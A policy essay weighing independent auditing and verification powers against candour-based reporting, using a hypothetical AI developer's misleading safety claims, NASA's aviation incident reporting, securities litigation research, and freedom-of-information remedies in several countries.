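The shortage of competent auditors is a harder objection to answer, and the proponents largely concede it. Few people understand these models well, many of those people own shares in the companies, and some audits also need specialists in biology or computer security. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, letting large audit firms hire specialist subcontractors, and setting up an accreditation scheme. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to audit the most dangerous models for fear of a lawsuit.

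Two California laws signed in September 2026 require people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029, and create a voluntary credential for organisations that want government recognition, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. To register, auditors mostly have to tell the state who they are, what they offer and which standards they follow, so registration will not by itself make them competent. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, but under one of them an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm.

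That could make a shallow audit attractive to a company with something to hide. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people, and Brundage and colleagues oppose giving companies a broad liability shield in return for weak audits. The Illinois audits begin in 2028. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the profession can do well encourages auditors to cut corners. This is a reason to phase the duty in, starting with the few developers whose mistakes could do the most harm.

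## The view that candour and independent sources matter more than checking powers

Some people doubt that verification powers would achieve much even with plenty of good auditors. An auditor works mostly from what other people have written down, and people write less and more guardedly if they expect someone to use it against them. These sceptics would rather make it safe to admit problems and gather evidence from sources the company doesn't control than check what it publishes.

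Part of their case is that penalties for misleading statements can deter honest companies from publishing uncertain results. Suppose an early test suggests that Heron might help a beginner make a pathogen. Larkfield's scientists disagree about how much the test means, but they want to publish the result anyway. The company's lawyers estimate a 2% chance that a court will later call the post misleading. If the fine is $1 million, publishing costs Larkfield $20,000 on average. If the post would earn only $5,000 worth of goodwill, the company will keep the result to itself, even though nobody there is dishonest and other developers could have used the warning.

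A legislature that relies on heavy fines makes this worse. Raising the fine to $50 million helps deter lies that are hard to detect, but it also raises the expected cost of the honest post to $1 million. Better detection need not raise that cost. If investigators can tell honest uncertainty from deceit, the lawyers' 2% should fall, and the expected cost with it. The argument therefore counts more against using penalties in place of checks than against checks themselves.

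### Audits that examine the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case against relying on audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wrote mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often couldn't judge the quality of the work directly, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for monitoring itself. Managers responded by producing the records that auditors wanted to see. Power argued that such audits reassured people more than they informed them, and that when an audit failed, people usually demanded more auditing.

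At Larkfield, such an auditor would confirm that the company has a written procedure for scoring tests and that a manager signed the form for each test. The faulty scoring program would pass because the staff followed the procedure. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu apply the term "audit-washing" to algorithm audits that deflect attention from the harms they should expose.

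A weak audit can even make discovery less likely. Suppose a hospital's security staff planned to send Heron ten requests like those in the pathogen test. Heron really refuses only 78% of them, so the chance that it helps at least once is

1 − 0.78¹⁰ = 92%.

That would give the hospital a reason to look further. If the staff decide not to because of a clean audit opinion, and the auditors catch this kind of fault only one time in ten, the hospital would have been better off without the audit.

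Power's criticism applies much less to an auditor who reads Heron's replies or repeats the test, because she is examining the model's behaviour directly. It applies more to the Illinois audits, which will check developers against standards the developers set themselves. Legislators who take the criticism seriously could specify what auditors must examine. If they abolished the audit instead, the scoring fault would still go unnoticed unless someone like the hospital's security staff looked for it.

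### How American pilots report their own mistakes

The best evidence for relying on candour comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

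The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. In 1975 it started a programme for reporting safety problems, but the programme had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. The FAA therefore agreed to fund a system run by NASA, the space agency, because NASA studies aviation but does not punish pilots. This system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976 and averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days. The contrast suggests that who receives the reports matters a great deal, but a senior FAA official had also insisted on strong immunity, so the two effects are hard to separate.

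Anyone in aviation can file a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the slip bearing the reporter's name as a receipt, and destroys the original report. The analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA promises not to ask for names, and a federal rule bars it from using the reports in enforcement actions, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA wrote in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

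The immunity is narrower than the confidentiality. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record that the pilot broke the rules, but it will waive the fine or suspension if she meets four conditions. She must prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. Reporting can therefore protect a pilot who drifts off her assigned altitude by mistake, but not one who leaves it deliberately to save time.

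The promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the pilot's name attached. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains why the agency values near misses as well as accident investigations. After an accident, the crew may be dead, and survivors have so much to lose by admitting an error that investigators often struggle to establish the facts. Near misses are much more common, and the pilots are alive to describe them.

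ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, and NASA puts the total since 1976 at more than 2.3 million. ASRS staff have issued over 8,150 alerts from these reports, about one for every 280. NASA has no authority to fix problems itself, so it sends the alerts to organisations that can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on a piece of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. After another, an FAA office discovered that two of its charts gave different directions for a holding pattern.

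NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger changes. One is a 1981 rule that keeps crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. Another is crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions. This is NASA's own account of its success, and the agency acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. The smaller repairs are easier to trace to particular reports.

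### What unverified reports cannot show

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that the agency does not verify the reports, and some of them are certainly wrong. In a guide to the data, the FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurement. It adds that some people who broke a rule may play down their fault in their reports, though this is becoming less common.

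A bigger problem for statistics is that nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Suppose one airport has 100 near misses a year and its pilots report half of them, while another has 200 and its pilots report a tenth. The database will contain 50 reports from the first airport and 20 from the second, making the safer airport look more than twice as dangerous. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't prove that flying became safer. The public database also contains fewer than 20% of the reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

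An expert panel reached the same conclusion in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). The panel wrote that reports cannot yield statistically valid measures of safety when people choose whether to submit them. Flight recorders can help, because an airline can collect data from every flight of every properly equipped aircraft, whether or not the crew noticed anything. But recorders don't show what the pilot intended. A recorder might show that an aircraft descended 300 feet too far, while the pilot's report explains that she misread a badly printed chart.

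An unverified report is often good enough for learning about hazards. When a pilot writes that two charts disagree, someone at the FAA can look at both charts. If the pilot is wrong, this wastes an hour. Punishing an airline or declaring it safer than a competitor takes much stronger evidence, because a false report could do real damage. The claim in Heron's system card that it refused 98% of requests also needs stronger evidence, because customers will use that rate to compare Heron with its rivals. ASRS gives little reason to accept such a figure without checking it.

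ASRS also works alongside an agency with strong powers. The waiver is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA could otherwise suspend her, and the FAA can still investigate violations it learns of in other ways. The system's record is good evidence that regulators should give people a safe way to admit mistakes, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if the FAA gave up its enforcement powers.

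### Do lawsuits silence companies?

Company forecasts provide a more direct test of whether liability makes organisations say less. In 1995 Congress gave American companies a safe harbour (protection from liability) for forward-looking statements such as profit forecasts and plans. Under the U.S. Code, investors cannot win a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors must still prove that whoever made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading.

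The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act. It does not cover financial statements or statements made in an initial public offering, and companies with a recent record of securities fraud cannot use it. Congress thus loosened the rules for predictions but kept them strict for reports of past events.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and drug companies before and after the law. Afterwards, more of the companies forecast their sales and earnings, and they issued more forecasts. The increase was largest among companies at the greatest risk of a lawsuit, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits had been holding them back. The forecasts were about as accurate as before. Stanford Business School (1998), describing an earlier version of the study,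 reported that the growth came mainly from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news.

This supports the claim that liability silences companies, but a comparison of the years before and after a law can also reflect other changes in the same period. In an early review, the SEC's staff also saw less of an effect, finding companies reluctant to disclose significantly more about the future than before.

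Later research on a court ruling found the opposite. In 1999 a federal appeals court made it harder for investors to sue companies in California and eight other western states. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared 467 companies in those states with 467 similar ones elsewhere, over the four years on either side of the ruling. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), the number of class actions, in which shareholders sue as a group, fell 50% more in those states than in the rest of the country. The two groups of companies had issued about the same number of forecasts before the ruling, but three years after it the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. After a 2007 Supreme Court decision made the standard more uniform across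 the country, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts again.

Most of the change was in forecasts of bad news. A company that expects a poor year may warn investors early partly because they could sue if it didn't, so a lower risk of lawsuits gives it less reason to warn them. Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, also studied companies in these states and found that both the quantity and quality of their disclosures rose and fell with the risk of lawsuits. This is stronger evidence than the 1995 comparison, because companies elsewhere show what would probably have happened without the ruling. The pressure on companies may be weaker now, because the Supreme Court decided in Macquarie's case that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission.

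The kind of lawsuit seems to matter. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually accusing its directors of mismanagement. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that after some states made these suits harder to file, companies issued more forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results. *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (2023) reexamined both natural experiments and found that although companies disclosed more often when derivative suits became harder, the gap between what better- and worse-informed investors knew also grew. The researchers pointed out that class actions under the anti-fraud rule are about disclosure, while derivative suits can concern much wider wrongdoing.

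Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023), in *Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation*, describe the effect of lawsuit risk on disclosure as contentious. A reasonable reading is that penalties for wrong forecasts make companies more cautious about forecasting, while penalties for hiding bad news make them reveal it sooner. The 1995 law mostly reduced the pressure over wrong forecasts, and the 1999 ruling reduced both kinds of pressure.

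Fear of lawsuits can also make companies write too much. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that lawyers advise companies to list every conceivable danger, from natural disasters to geopolitical tension, so that investors cannot later accuse them of failing to warn. He called these sections "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). One of his ideas was a new safe harbour for companies that fail to report how a highly publicised event affected them, as Corso (2026) explains in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*. Investor groups objected that they still needed to be able to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

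The long lists may be more useful than Atkins suggests. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of being sued gave more warnings, revised them more from year to year and wrote them in more readable language. They had a reason to do this, because meaningful warnings are one way to bring a forecast under the safe harbour.

### Talking about catastrophic risk

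Critics of California's SB 53 worry that its ban on misleading statements will lead developers to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, in interviews and blog posts as well as in formal reports. Statements about such risks are often predictions, like profit forecasts, so the 1995 evidence gives this worry some support.

But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage these risks, whereas companies could choose whether to issue a forecast. Larkfield cannot leave the subject out of its safety framework without breaking that duty. It can still write vaguely, and it can tell its scientists to stop discussing the subject on podcasts, where no law requires them to speak. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce the danger, although cautious lawyers may not want to rely on it. Informal talk, such as the post about Heron's ambiguous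 early test, is therefore most likely to be lost.

A legislature could make the same distinction that Congress made in 1995. It could protect a developer that writes "we expect our next model to be able to break into poorly defended networks" and turns out to be wrong, if the developer explained the uncertainty. It could still penalise a false account of a test the developer had already run. Larkfield would then risk little by publishing a tentative warning, but publishing the invented 98% figure would remain illegal.

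### When the reporter is a company

A pilot has good reasons to be honest with NASA. She is on the aircraft herself, a report takes little effort, and the waiver protects her right to fly. NASA can keep her anonymous because she is one of thousands of pilots.

Larkfield's identity would be much harder to hide. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so rivals might still work out whose model was involved in an incident even with the names removed. A waiver would also be worth much less to the company. Suppose Heron comes close to causing a serious accident, and reporting this would delay the next model at a cost of $100 million. Immunity from a $1 million fine won't persuade Larkfield to report it. If outsiders have at most a 5% chance of discovering the incident, the fine for concealing it would have to exceed $2 billion. With a 50% chance, about $200 million would be enough.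 When a company has this much at stake, its candour depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to discover the incident.

The FAA offers companies and pilots different terms for reporting their own violations. Its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes a separate programme for aircraft manufacturers that disclose their own apparent violations. Under an older scheme for companies, the FAA could refuse leniency if it doubted a company was qualified to do its work, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*. Companies using the older scheme also reported to the FAA itself, which could shut them down, whereas pilots report to NASA.

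Companies can still be candid when they benefit from it. Several airlines began analysing their own flight-recorder data in the 1990s, and by 2009 the FAA was planning to add such data to a shared system run by an outside organisation. A crash frightens every airline's passengers, so each airline benefits if the others learn from its near misses. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing a disaster that would turn the public against all of them. But they also advertise the safety of their models, so admitting a safety problem is more useful to a rival.

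An AI reporting system could instead take reports from employees, whose position is more like a pilot's. An engineer could tell a neutral body that Heron had broken into 9 of 20 networks, and the body could warn other developers to run the same test on their own models. Nobody would need to verify her report first, because the other developers would soon find out by running the test. She would run a greater risk than most pilots, because only a few colleagues know about the test and Larkfield might guess who had reported it. SB 53 protects some employees who raise such concerns, but it cannot make them anonymous.

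Her report would not be enough to penalise Larkfield for leaving the hacking test out of the card. The company could answer that she had misunderstood a trial run, or that the test concerned a different model. To settle the matter, an official would need the results file, which Larkfield could refuse to hand over unless the law gave the official power to demand it.

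## Freedom of information: what happens to false and incomplete answers

Public bodies are already subject to powers like the one Larkfield's regulator would need. If a British council tells a resident that it has no records on a subject, she can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can demand an explanation and order the council to search again. Other countries offer different remedies, but most, like Britain's, are for requesters who think a public body has withheld something. They do little for someone who has received every record and thinks the records are wrong.

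### A right to the records, whatever they say

The ICO's *Determining whether we hold information* describes a request for the number of work permits that nine named technology employers had obtained in 2005 and 2006. The Home Office objected that it was unsure how accurately and consistently staff had recorded some of the data. The tribunal that hears appeals against the Commissioner's decisions thought this irrelevant, because the Freedom of Information Act gives a right to "information which is held, not information which is accurate".

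The rule helped the requester in that case. If a department could refuse a request whenever it doubted its own data, it would have an excuse to withhold its worst records, and outsiders would never learn how bad they were.

The rule is much less helpful to someone who wants to prove that a figure is wrong. In 2022, John Harrison asked an NHS trust about serious incidents and deaths at its hospitals in York and Scarborough. He believed that the trust was under-reporting deaths and wanted a ruling that its figures were false. The Information Commissioner replied that even if he were right, an unreported incident would presumably have left no record, so the trust would have nothing to disclose. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in March 2025 (*John Harrison v The Information Commissioner*). It said that neither it nor the Commissioner had the job of verifying the figures, and it made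 no finding about whether the trust had under-reported deaths.

Suppose twelve patients at a hospital died after poor care and the staff recorded nine of the deaths. If someone asks for the number on record, the hospital complies with the Act if it answers nine, but not if it answers eight, because that leaves out a death it recorded.

There is a practical case for not giving the Commissioner power to check whether disclosed information is true. To check the figure of nine, he would need doctors to review the medical notes of every patient who died. The next complaint might be about potholes or school dinners, and he would need different experts. Other bodies already inspect hospitals and schools, and the Act lets the public see what those inspectors wrote. But a requester who suspects that a figure is false has to persuade one of those bodies to look into it, and her request doesn't oblige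 any of them to do so.

Harrison did get more records by appealing, which corrected an omission the Commissioner had missed. He had asked about "de-escalation" reports, and the trust took this to mean incidents it had first declared serious and later removed from the list, so it left out records of the incidents that had stayed on the list. In January 2023 the Commissioner concluded that the trust held nothing more within the scope of the request. In July the tribunal ordered the trust to explain itself in writing, and in August the trust released the missing records.

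### How the UK checks for missing records

When a requester says that something is missing, the ICO asks which files and email accounts the authority's staff searched, what keywords they used and whether the authority had any business or legal reason to keep such a record. It then decides whether the authority holds more on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of proof. The ICO can therefore accept an answer that has a substantial chance of being incomplete.

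The leading case is a 2007 decision about the Environment Agency, in which the tribunal observed that a large organisation can seldom be certain it has found everything. The tribunal said it would consider how well the authority had understood the request, how widely and carefully it had searched, and whether documents from elsewhere suggested it had more. According to the ICO's guidance, the case also established that the Commissioner may rely on the authority's own search, provided it was appropriate and thorough. The regulator therefore normally assesses the authority's account of its search rather than searching the records itself.

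If an authority won't explain itself, the Commissioner can serve an information notice, a binding demand for information. Under the Act, an authority that knowingly or recklessly gives a false reply to the notice has failed to comply with it, and the High Court can treat this as contempt. A judge can also give the Commissioner a warrant to enter premises and inspect records. The blog Information Rights and Wrongs explains that ignoring the Commissioner's final decision in a case can also lead to contempt proceedings. But there is no equivalent penalty for simply writing something false to the person who made the request.

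These powers work best when the requester has something to compare the answer with. The Upper Tribunal's *Andrew Preston -v- (1) The Information Commissioner (2) C.C. West Yorkshire Police* (2022) is an unusually thorough example. Preston asked West Yorkshire Police for the dates and outcomes of every information request the force had handled since June 2014. He received more than 7,700 entries, some of which showed the police answering requests before receiving them. Preston then compared the entries with figures that the police had supplied to a national body, which had passed them to the ICO. He identified 32 requests that seemed to be missing from his data for the seven months from September 2019, and 212 for April 2015 to June 2019.

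The Commissioner replied that she could not assess accuracy. The lower tribunal accepted the police barrister's explanation that the two sets of figures were answers to different questions. But the police had provided no witness statement or report to support this, and in December 2022 the Upper Tribunal ordered a new hearing. It agreed that errors in the data did not matter in themselves, but said they were evidence that the police might hold undisclosed records. The police had to respond with evidence of their own. The judge also found nothing to suggest that anyone had falsified the data, and criticised Preston for alleging it.

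A tribunal can therefore hear a complaint about accuracy if the requester can turn it into a complaint about a missing record. Preston could do this because the police had reported the same activity to someone else. Harrison also compared his figures with other published data, but he could not tell the tribunal what further record the trust might hold.

Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal allows appeal in Harron v Information Commissioner* reports a case from July 2026 that shows how long the process can take. In January 2022, Liam Harron asked Rotherham council for messages between its leader and its chief executive about statements to the media. The council said it had none. The Commissioner found that answer inadequate and ordered a new search, but the council then refused the request as vexatious. The tribunal overturned the refusal in June 2024, and the council again said it had none.

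The ICO's investigation identified a relevant email from 2016, which the council had already given Harron in response to another request. The council disclosed it again, and the Commissioner concluded that no more existed. Harron appealed. The tribunal asked the council how it had found the email when it had deleted the sender's account in 2018. In June 2026 the council admitted that its evidence had been wrong. It had said its search was broad, but it had looked only for messages sent directly between two addresses. A wider search in August 2025 had found exchanges between the leader and local residents on the same subject, though the council argued that the Act did not cover these. The tribunal ordered the council to answer the request again, four and a half years after Harron made it.

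The result supports the argument for verification powers, because the council made the admission after a direct question from a body it could not ignore. But the question arose from an email Harron already had. Without that email, everyone might well have accepted the council's account of a thorough search, as the Commissioner had.

### Records that nobody made or kept

The Act does not require officials to write things down. Christopher Cawthorne wanted to know why Essex County Council had changed its web page for reporting potholes. The council said it had no recorded reason because staff had treated the change as minor. According to Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal upholds ICO decision in Cawthorne v Information Commissioner pothole webpage dispute*, he objected that the officer who made the change had also handled his request. The tribunal found no sign of a motive to mislead him and upheld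 the council's answer. It considered what the council had recorded and kept rather than what it should have recorded. The same test can defeat a request about an object the authority still owns. In one case from the ICO's guidance, someone asked for the make and model of the tape measure a council had used on a planning visit. The council had several tape measures but no record of which one the officer took.

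Officials who expect awkward questions can therefore protect themselves by writing less down, and the adequacy-of-search test does nothing to discourage them. This gives some support to those who doubt that powers to check disclosures are enough. If the council had no record, as it said, better search powers would not have helped Cawthorne, but a separate duty to record the reasons for decisions might have.

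Requesters also get no further when records have been lost. In January 2026 the Commissioner found that Fermanagh and Omagh District Council had broken the Act because it could not supply some papers about dog-breeding licences. Staff had destroyed them by mistake during a data compliance check, according to The Fermanagh Herald's *Fermanagh and Omagh Council in breach of FOI law* (2026). The Commissioner accepted this explanation and required no further action because the council had disclosed everything it still had.

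### Prosecutions for hiding records

Section 77 of the Act makes it a crime for anyone at a public authority to alter, deface, block, erase, destroy or conceal a record in order to keep it from a requester who was entitled to it (*Offence of altering etc. records with intent to prevent disclosure*, 2018). Sending a false reply is not on that list, though falsely stating that no record exists might sometimes amount to concealing one. An official who invents a statistic in a reply and leaves the true figure in the files may escape conviction under the section unless a prosecutor can show that he concealed the file.

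Miller (2026) reports in *Freedom of Information in the news* that prosecutors have used section 77 three times in more than 20 years. The first case, against an employee of Thanet District Council in Kent, ended in an acquittal in 2018.

The second concerned a requester who believed that someone at Whitchurch Town Council in Shropshire had fabricated parts of a meeting's minutes, and who asked for the audio recording, according to the ICO's *Council employee fined £400 for illegally deleted audio file*. The town clerk replied that the council had already deleted the recording in line with its policy. This was false when she sent it. She deleted the recording over the following days, as DLA Piper's *Facts of the matter* explains, destroying the one piece of evidence that could have settled whether the minutes were accurate. In 2020 a court fined her £400, and she also had to pay £1,493 in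 costs and a £40 surcharge (ICO, 2023).

In August 2026 a judge in Northern Ireland convicted Anne Donaghy, former chief executive of Mid and East Antrim Council, on two charges over the deletion of an email. In early 2021 she had written to the British government about post-Brexit port inspections and threats to council staff, and had assistants forward the letter to politicians in the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), including Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's first minister. A journalist and another requester asked for related correspondence. The Irish Times' *Audio recording showed ex-NI council chief's 'dismay' over sending of email copy* (2026) reports the prosecution's case that Donaghy worried about being seen as "the DUP's person". She said she was trying to keep Foster's personal email address from leaking.

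Donaghy admitted to police that she had asked an assistant to delete the email, so the prosecution had to prove why. Its evidence included a recording made on the assistant's pen. The Irish Times' *Ex-council chief sought to delete emails* (2026) reports that the court heard Donaghy ask the assistant to delete the email. When Donaghy learned that the council's information team already had a copy, she said "Oh no." According to Miller, this reaction was one of the judge's reasons for finding that Donaghy meant to prevent disclosure. In another recording, a second assistant told a different director that she would not delete any emails. The judge acquitted that director and cleared Donaghy of trying to have a second email deleted. The judge fined Donaghy £750 for each of her two convictions, according to The Irish Times' *Former Antrim council chief convicted of deleting email subject to FOI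 Act* (2026). Donaghy maintains her innocence, and her lawyers said she would contest the findings.

Few cases will come with a recording of the crucial conversation. Section 77 requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the official meant to prevent disclosure, and an official who deletes an email can usually offer an innocent reason. Information Rights and Wrongs gives another reason for the lack of cases: the ICO has only six months from the offence to start a prosecution. The Rotherham dispute took more than four years. If somebody there had destroyed a record at the start, which nobody has suggested, the time limit would have expired long before the tribunal asked its question.

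The small number of prosecutions does not show that the offence is rare. The same blog reported in December 2022 that the ICO had opened four section 77 cases about government departments since 2018, two of them about the Cabinet Office. All four had closed, and the ICO would not say what had happened. In May 2025 someone asked the ICO for any central log of complaints about the offence, and the ICO's *IC-383598-V5T2* (2025) records that the office held no such information. Without a count of allegations, nobody can work out what share of them leads to court.

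The fines are also too small to deter much by themselves. If an official expects a £1,500 fine and a 1% chance of conviction, deleting an awkward email costs £15 on average. Public disgrace and the loss of a career would deter officials far more.

According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, a bill now before Parliament would create a broader offence of misleading the public and oblige public bodies and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations. The bill grew out of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster and the official failures that followed. It may not help with requests for information, because a false letter to one person might not count as misleading the public.

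### Other countries' penalties for false answers

Mexico made the same distinction between records and facts as Britain. In a ruling known as criterion 31/10, its federal institute for access to information held that it had no authority to decide whether the documents public bodies supplied were truthful. In March 2025 Mexico abolished the institute, by then known as INAI, and gave its transparency work to the Anti-Corruption and Good Governance Ministry, which runs it through a new body called Transparencia para el Pueblo. INAI was independent of the government, but the ministry is part of the president's cabinet, so a requester who thinks a federal ministry has hidden a document must now appeal to another part of the same government.

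Brazil's 2011 access law makes it misconduct for officials to intentionally supply incorrect, incomplete or imprecise information, and federal civil servants who do so face at least a suspension. This covers invented statistics, which section 77 probably does not. However, someone still has to notice that a figure is false and prove that the official knew it was.

India's Right to Information Act goes further than either. Every public authority has an information officer who must answer requests within 30 days. An information commission can fine officers personally for knowingly giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for unreasonable delay or refusal. The fine for delay is 250 rupees (less than $3) a day, and no fine can exceed 25,000 rupees. Officers have to prove that they acted reasonably and diligently, whereas in Britain the prosecutor has to prove guilt. The commissions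 can also summon witnesses and examine any record that the Act covers.

On paper this is close to what supporters of verification want, but the commissions rarely use the fines. *Press Release 2025* (2025), from Satark Nagrik Sangathan, a citizens' group that studies the commissions every year, reports that in 2024-25 the commissions imposed no penalty in 98% of the cases where they potentially could have. The group's figure for 2021-22 was 95%, and the Deccan Herald reports that the commissions imposed 5,805 penalties that year.

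These percentages are estimates. According to The Hindu, an earlier edition relied on previous analyses, which had found that 59% of cases recorded at least one violation that the law punishes. The researchers applied that rate to the almost 117,000 cases that the commissions in the study had disposed of between January 2018 and March 2019, and concluded that about 68,900 should have led to a penalty. The violations include late replies and unjustified refusals as well as false answers, so we can't tell from the 98% how often an officer who lies escapes a fine. Lies are harder to spot than delays, so such officers probably escape at least as often.

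Official data from Haryana show a similar pattern. The state's commission sent more than 33,000 notices asking officers to explain delays, refusals or incomplete answers, and imposed penalties in about 4,000 cases, or 12%, according to the Hindustan Times' *20 years of RTI in Haryana*. Many of the officers didn't pay, and the state's anti-corruption ombudsman found that they owed nearly 29.5 million rupees, according to the newspaper's *Haryana yet to recover ₹2.9 crore RTI penalties from 1,700 errant officers*. After the state ordered deductions from salaries and pensions in February 2026, it recovered about 1.2 million rupees.

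With a 2% chance of the maximum fine, the average cost to an officer is

0.02 × 25,000 = 500 rupees,

the same as for answering two days late. Even this assumes that the requester pursues the case to a commission, which can take a very long time. The group's 2025-26 study found 385,716 cases waiting at the end of June 2026, and DT Next's *Tamil Nadu ranks 5th among states with most information commission backlog* gives its estimate that a new appeal in Madhya Pradesh would take more than 19 years. Commissions also send appeals back without deciding them. The Daily Excelsior's *RTI At 21* (2026) reports that nine commissions returned 37,701 cases in the year, some of them, according to the group's founder, over defects as small as missing page numbers.

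When a commission does impose the maximum penalty, it is usually for a fault visible in the answer itself. In 2022 Akshay Kumar Malhotra asked Delhi's city government about its programme for sterilising and vaccinating stray dogs, including what it had paid the charities that did the work. Officials told him to ask the charities. After more than three years the Central Information Commission found "deliberate resistance", imposed a 25,000-rupee penalty and awarded Malhotra 10,000 rupees, according to the Hindustan Times' *CIC cites 'deliberate resistance'; orders MCD to disclose stray dog records*. Anyone who read the officials' reply could see that it did not answer the question. If they had sent him invented payment figures instead, he would have needed the charities' accounts to discover that the figures were false.

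In India, enacting verification powers has not been enough to make them work, because the commissions have too many cases and have been unwilling to impose the fines. This does not show that the powers are useless, but a country that copied the Indian statute without paying for enough commissioners could end up with the same backlog.

### The American presumption of good faith

In the United States, a requester who thinks an agency has hidden something can sue under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The agency usually responds with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an official describes the search. The court asks whether the agency could reasonably expect its search to find all the relevant documents. It presumes that the official is writing in good faith. To overcome that presumption, the requester needs more than speculation that other documents exist. She needs evidence, such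 as a document that mentions another one.

Without the presumption that agencies describe their searches in good faith, every dissatisfied requester could insist on questioning officials under oath, which would take up much of the courts' time. Most officials probably describe their searches honestly. But the presumption helps the agency most when the requester knows least, because someone who has received no records has no evidence to contradict the agency's affidavit.

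In 2006, Muslim organisations and individuals in southern California asked the FBI for its records about them. The FBI produced a few pages, with parts blacked out as irrelevant to the request. The requesters sued in *Islamic Shura Council of Southern California v. FBI*. The judge ordered the government to show him the full documents in private, and it then revealed that it had more relevant records, which it had not mentioned to the requesters or to him. In 2011 he ruled that the government had misled the court. The government had argued that national security required this, but the judge replied that it could have told him the truth confidentially.

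The requesters suspected that the FBI was holding something back, but they could not have proved it. The judge found out because he had the legal power to see the documents and chose to use it. The discovery did the requesters little good, because he agreed that the government could keep the additional records secret. He later ordered the government to pay some of their legal fees as a punishment, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2013 on procedural grounds, so in the earlier formula the judge had raised the chance of detection while the penalty remained zero.

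The other failure came from the State Department. In December 2012 Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked the department for records showing how many email accounts Hillary Clinton had used as secretary of state. In May 2013 the department replied that it had found no such records. Clinton had used a private account for official business, and dozens of senior officials had exchanged emails with her through it.

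The answer stood for nearly two years, until *The New York Times* revealed the private account in March 2015, after a congressional committee investigating an attack on American diplomats in Libya had sought Clinton's emails. Her successor, John Kerry, then asked the department's inspector general, who had access to its staff and files, to examine its record-keeping. In January 2016 the inspector general reported that some of the department's replies to requests about the secretary's office had been inaccurate or incomplete. Clinton's chief of staff had learned of the watchdog group's request when it arrived, but the inspector general found no evidence that she or the other senior officials who knew about it had reviewed the search results or approved the reply.

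The people who answered may not have lied, because the staff who searched the files could have found nothing while others in the building knew the answer. A sincere affidavit from the searchers could still have misled a court. Such failures are a reason to give an investigator access to staff as well as to the official record, because the missing fact here was common knowledge among people nobody had thought to ask.

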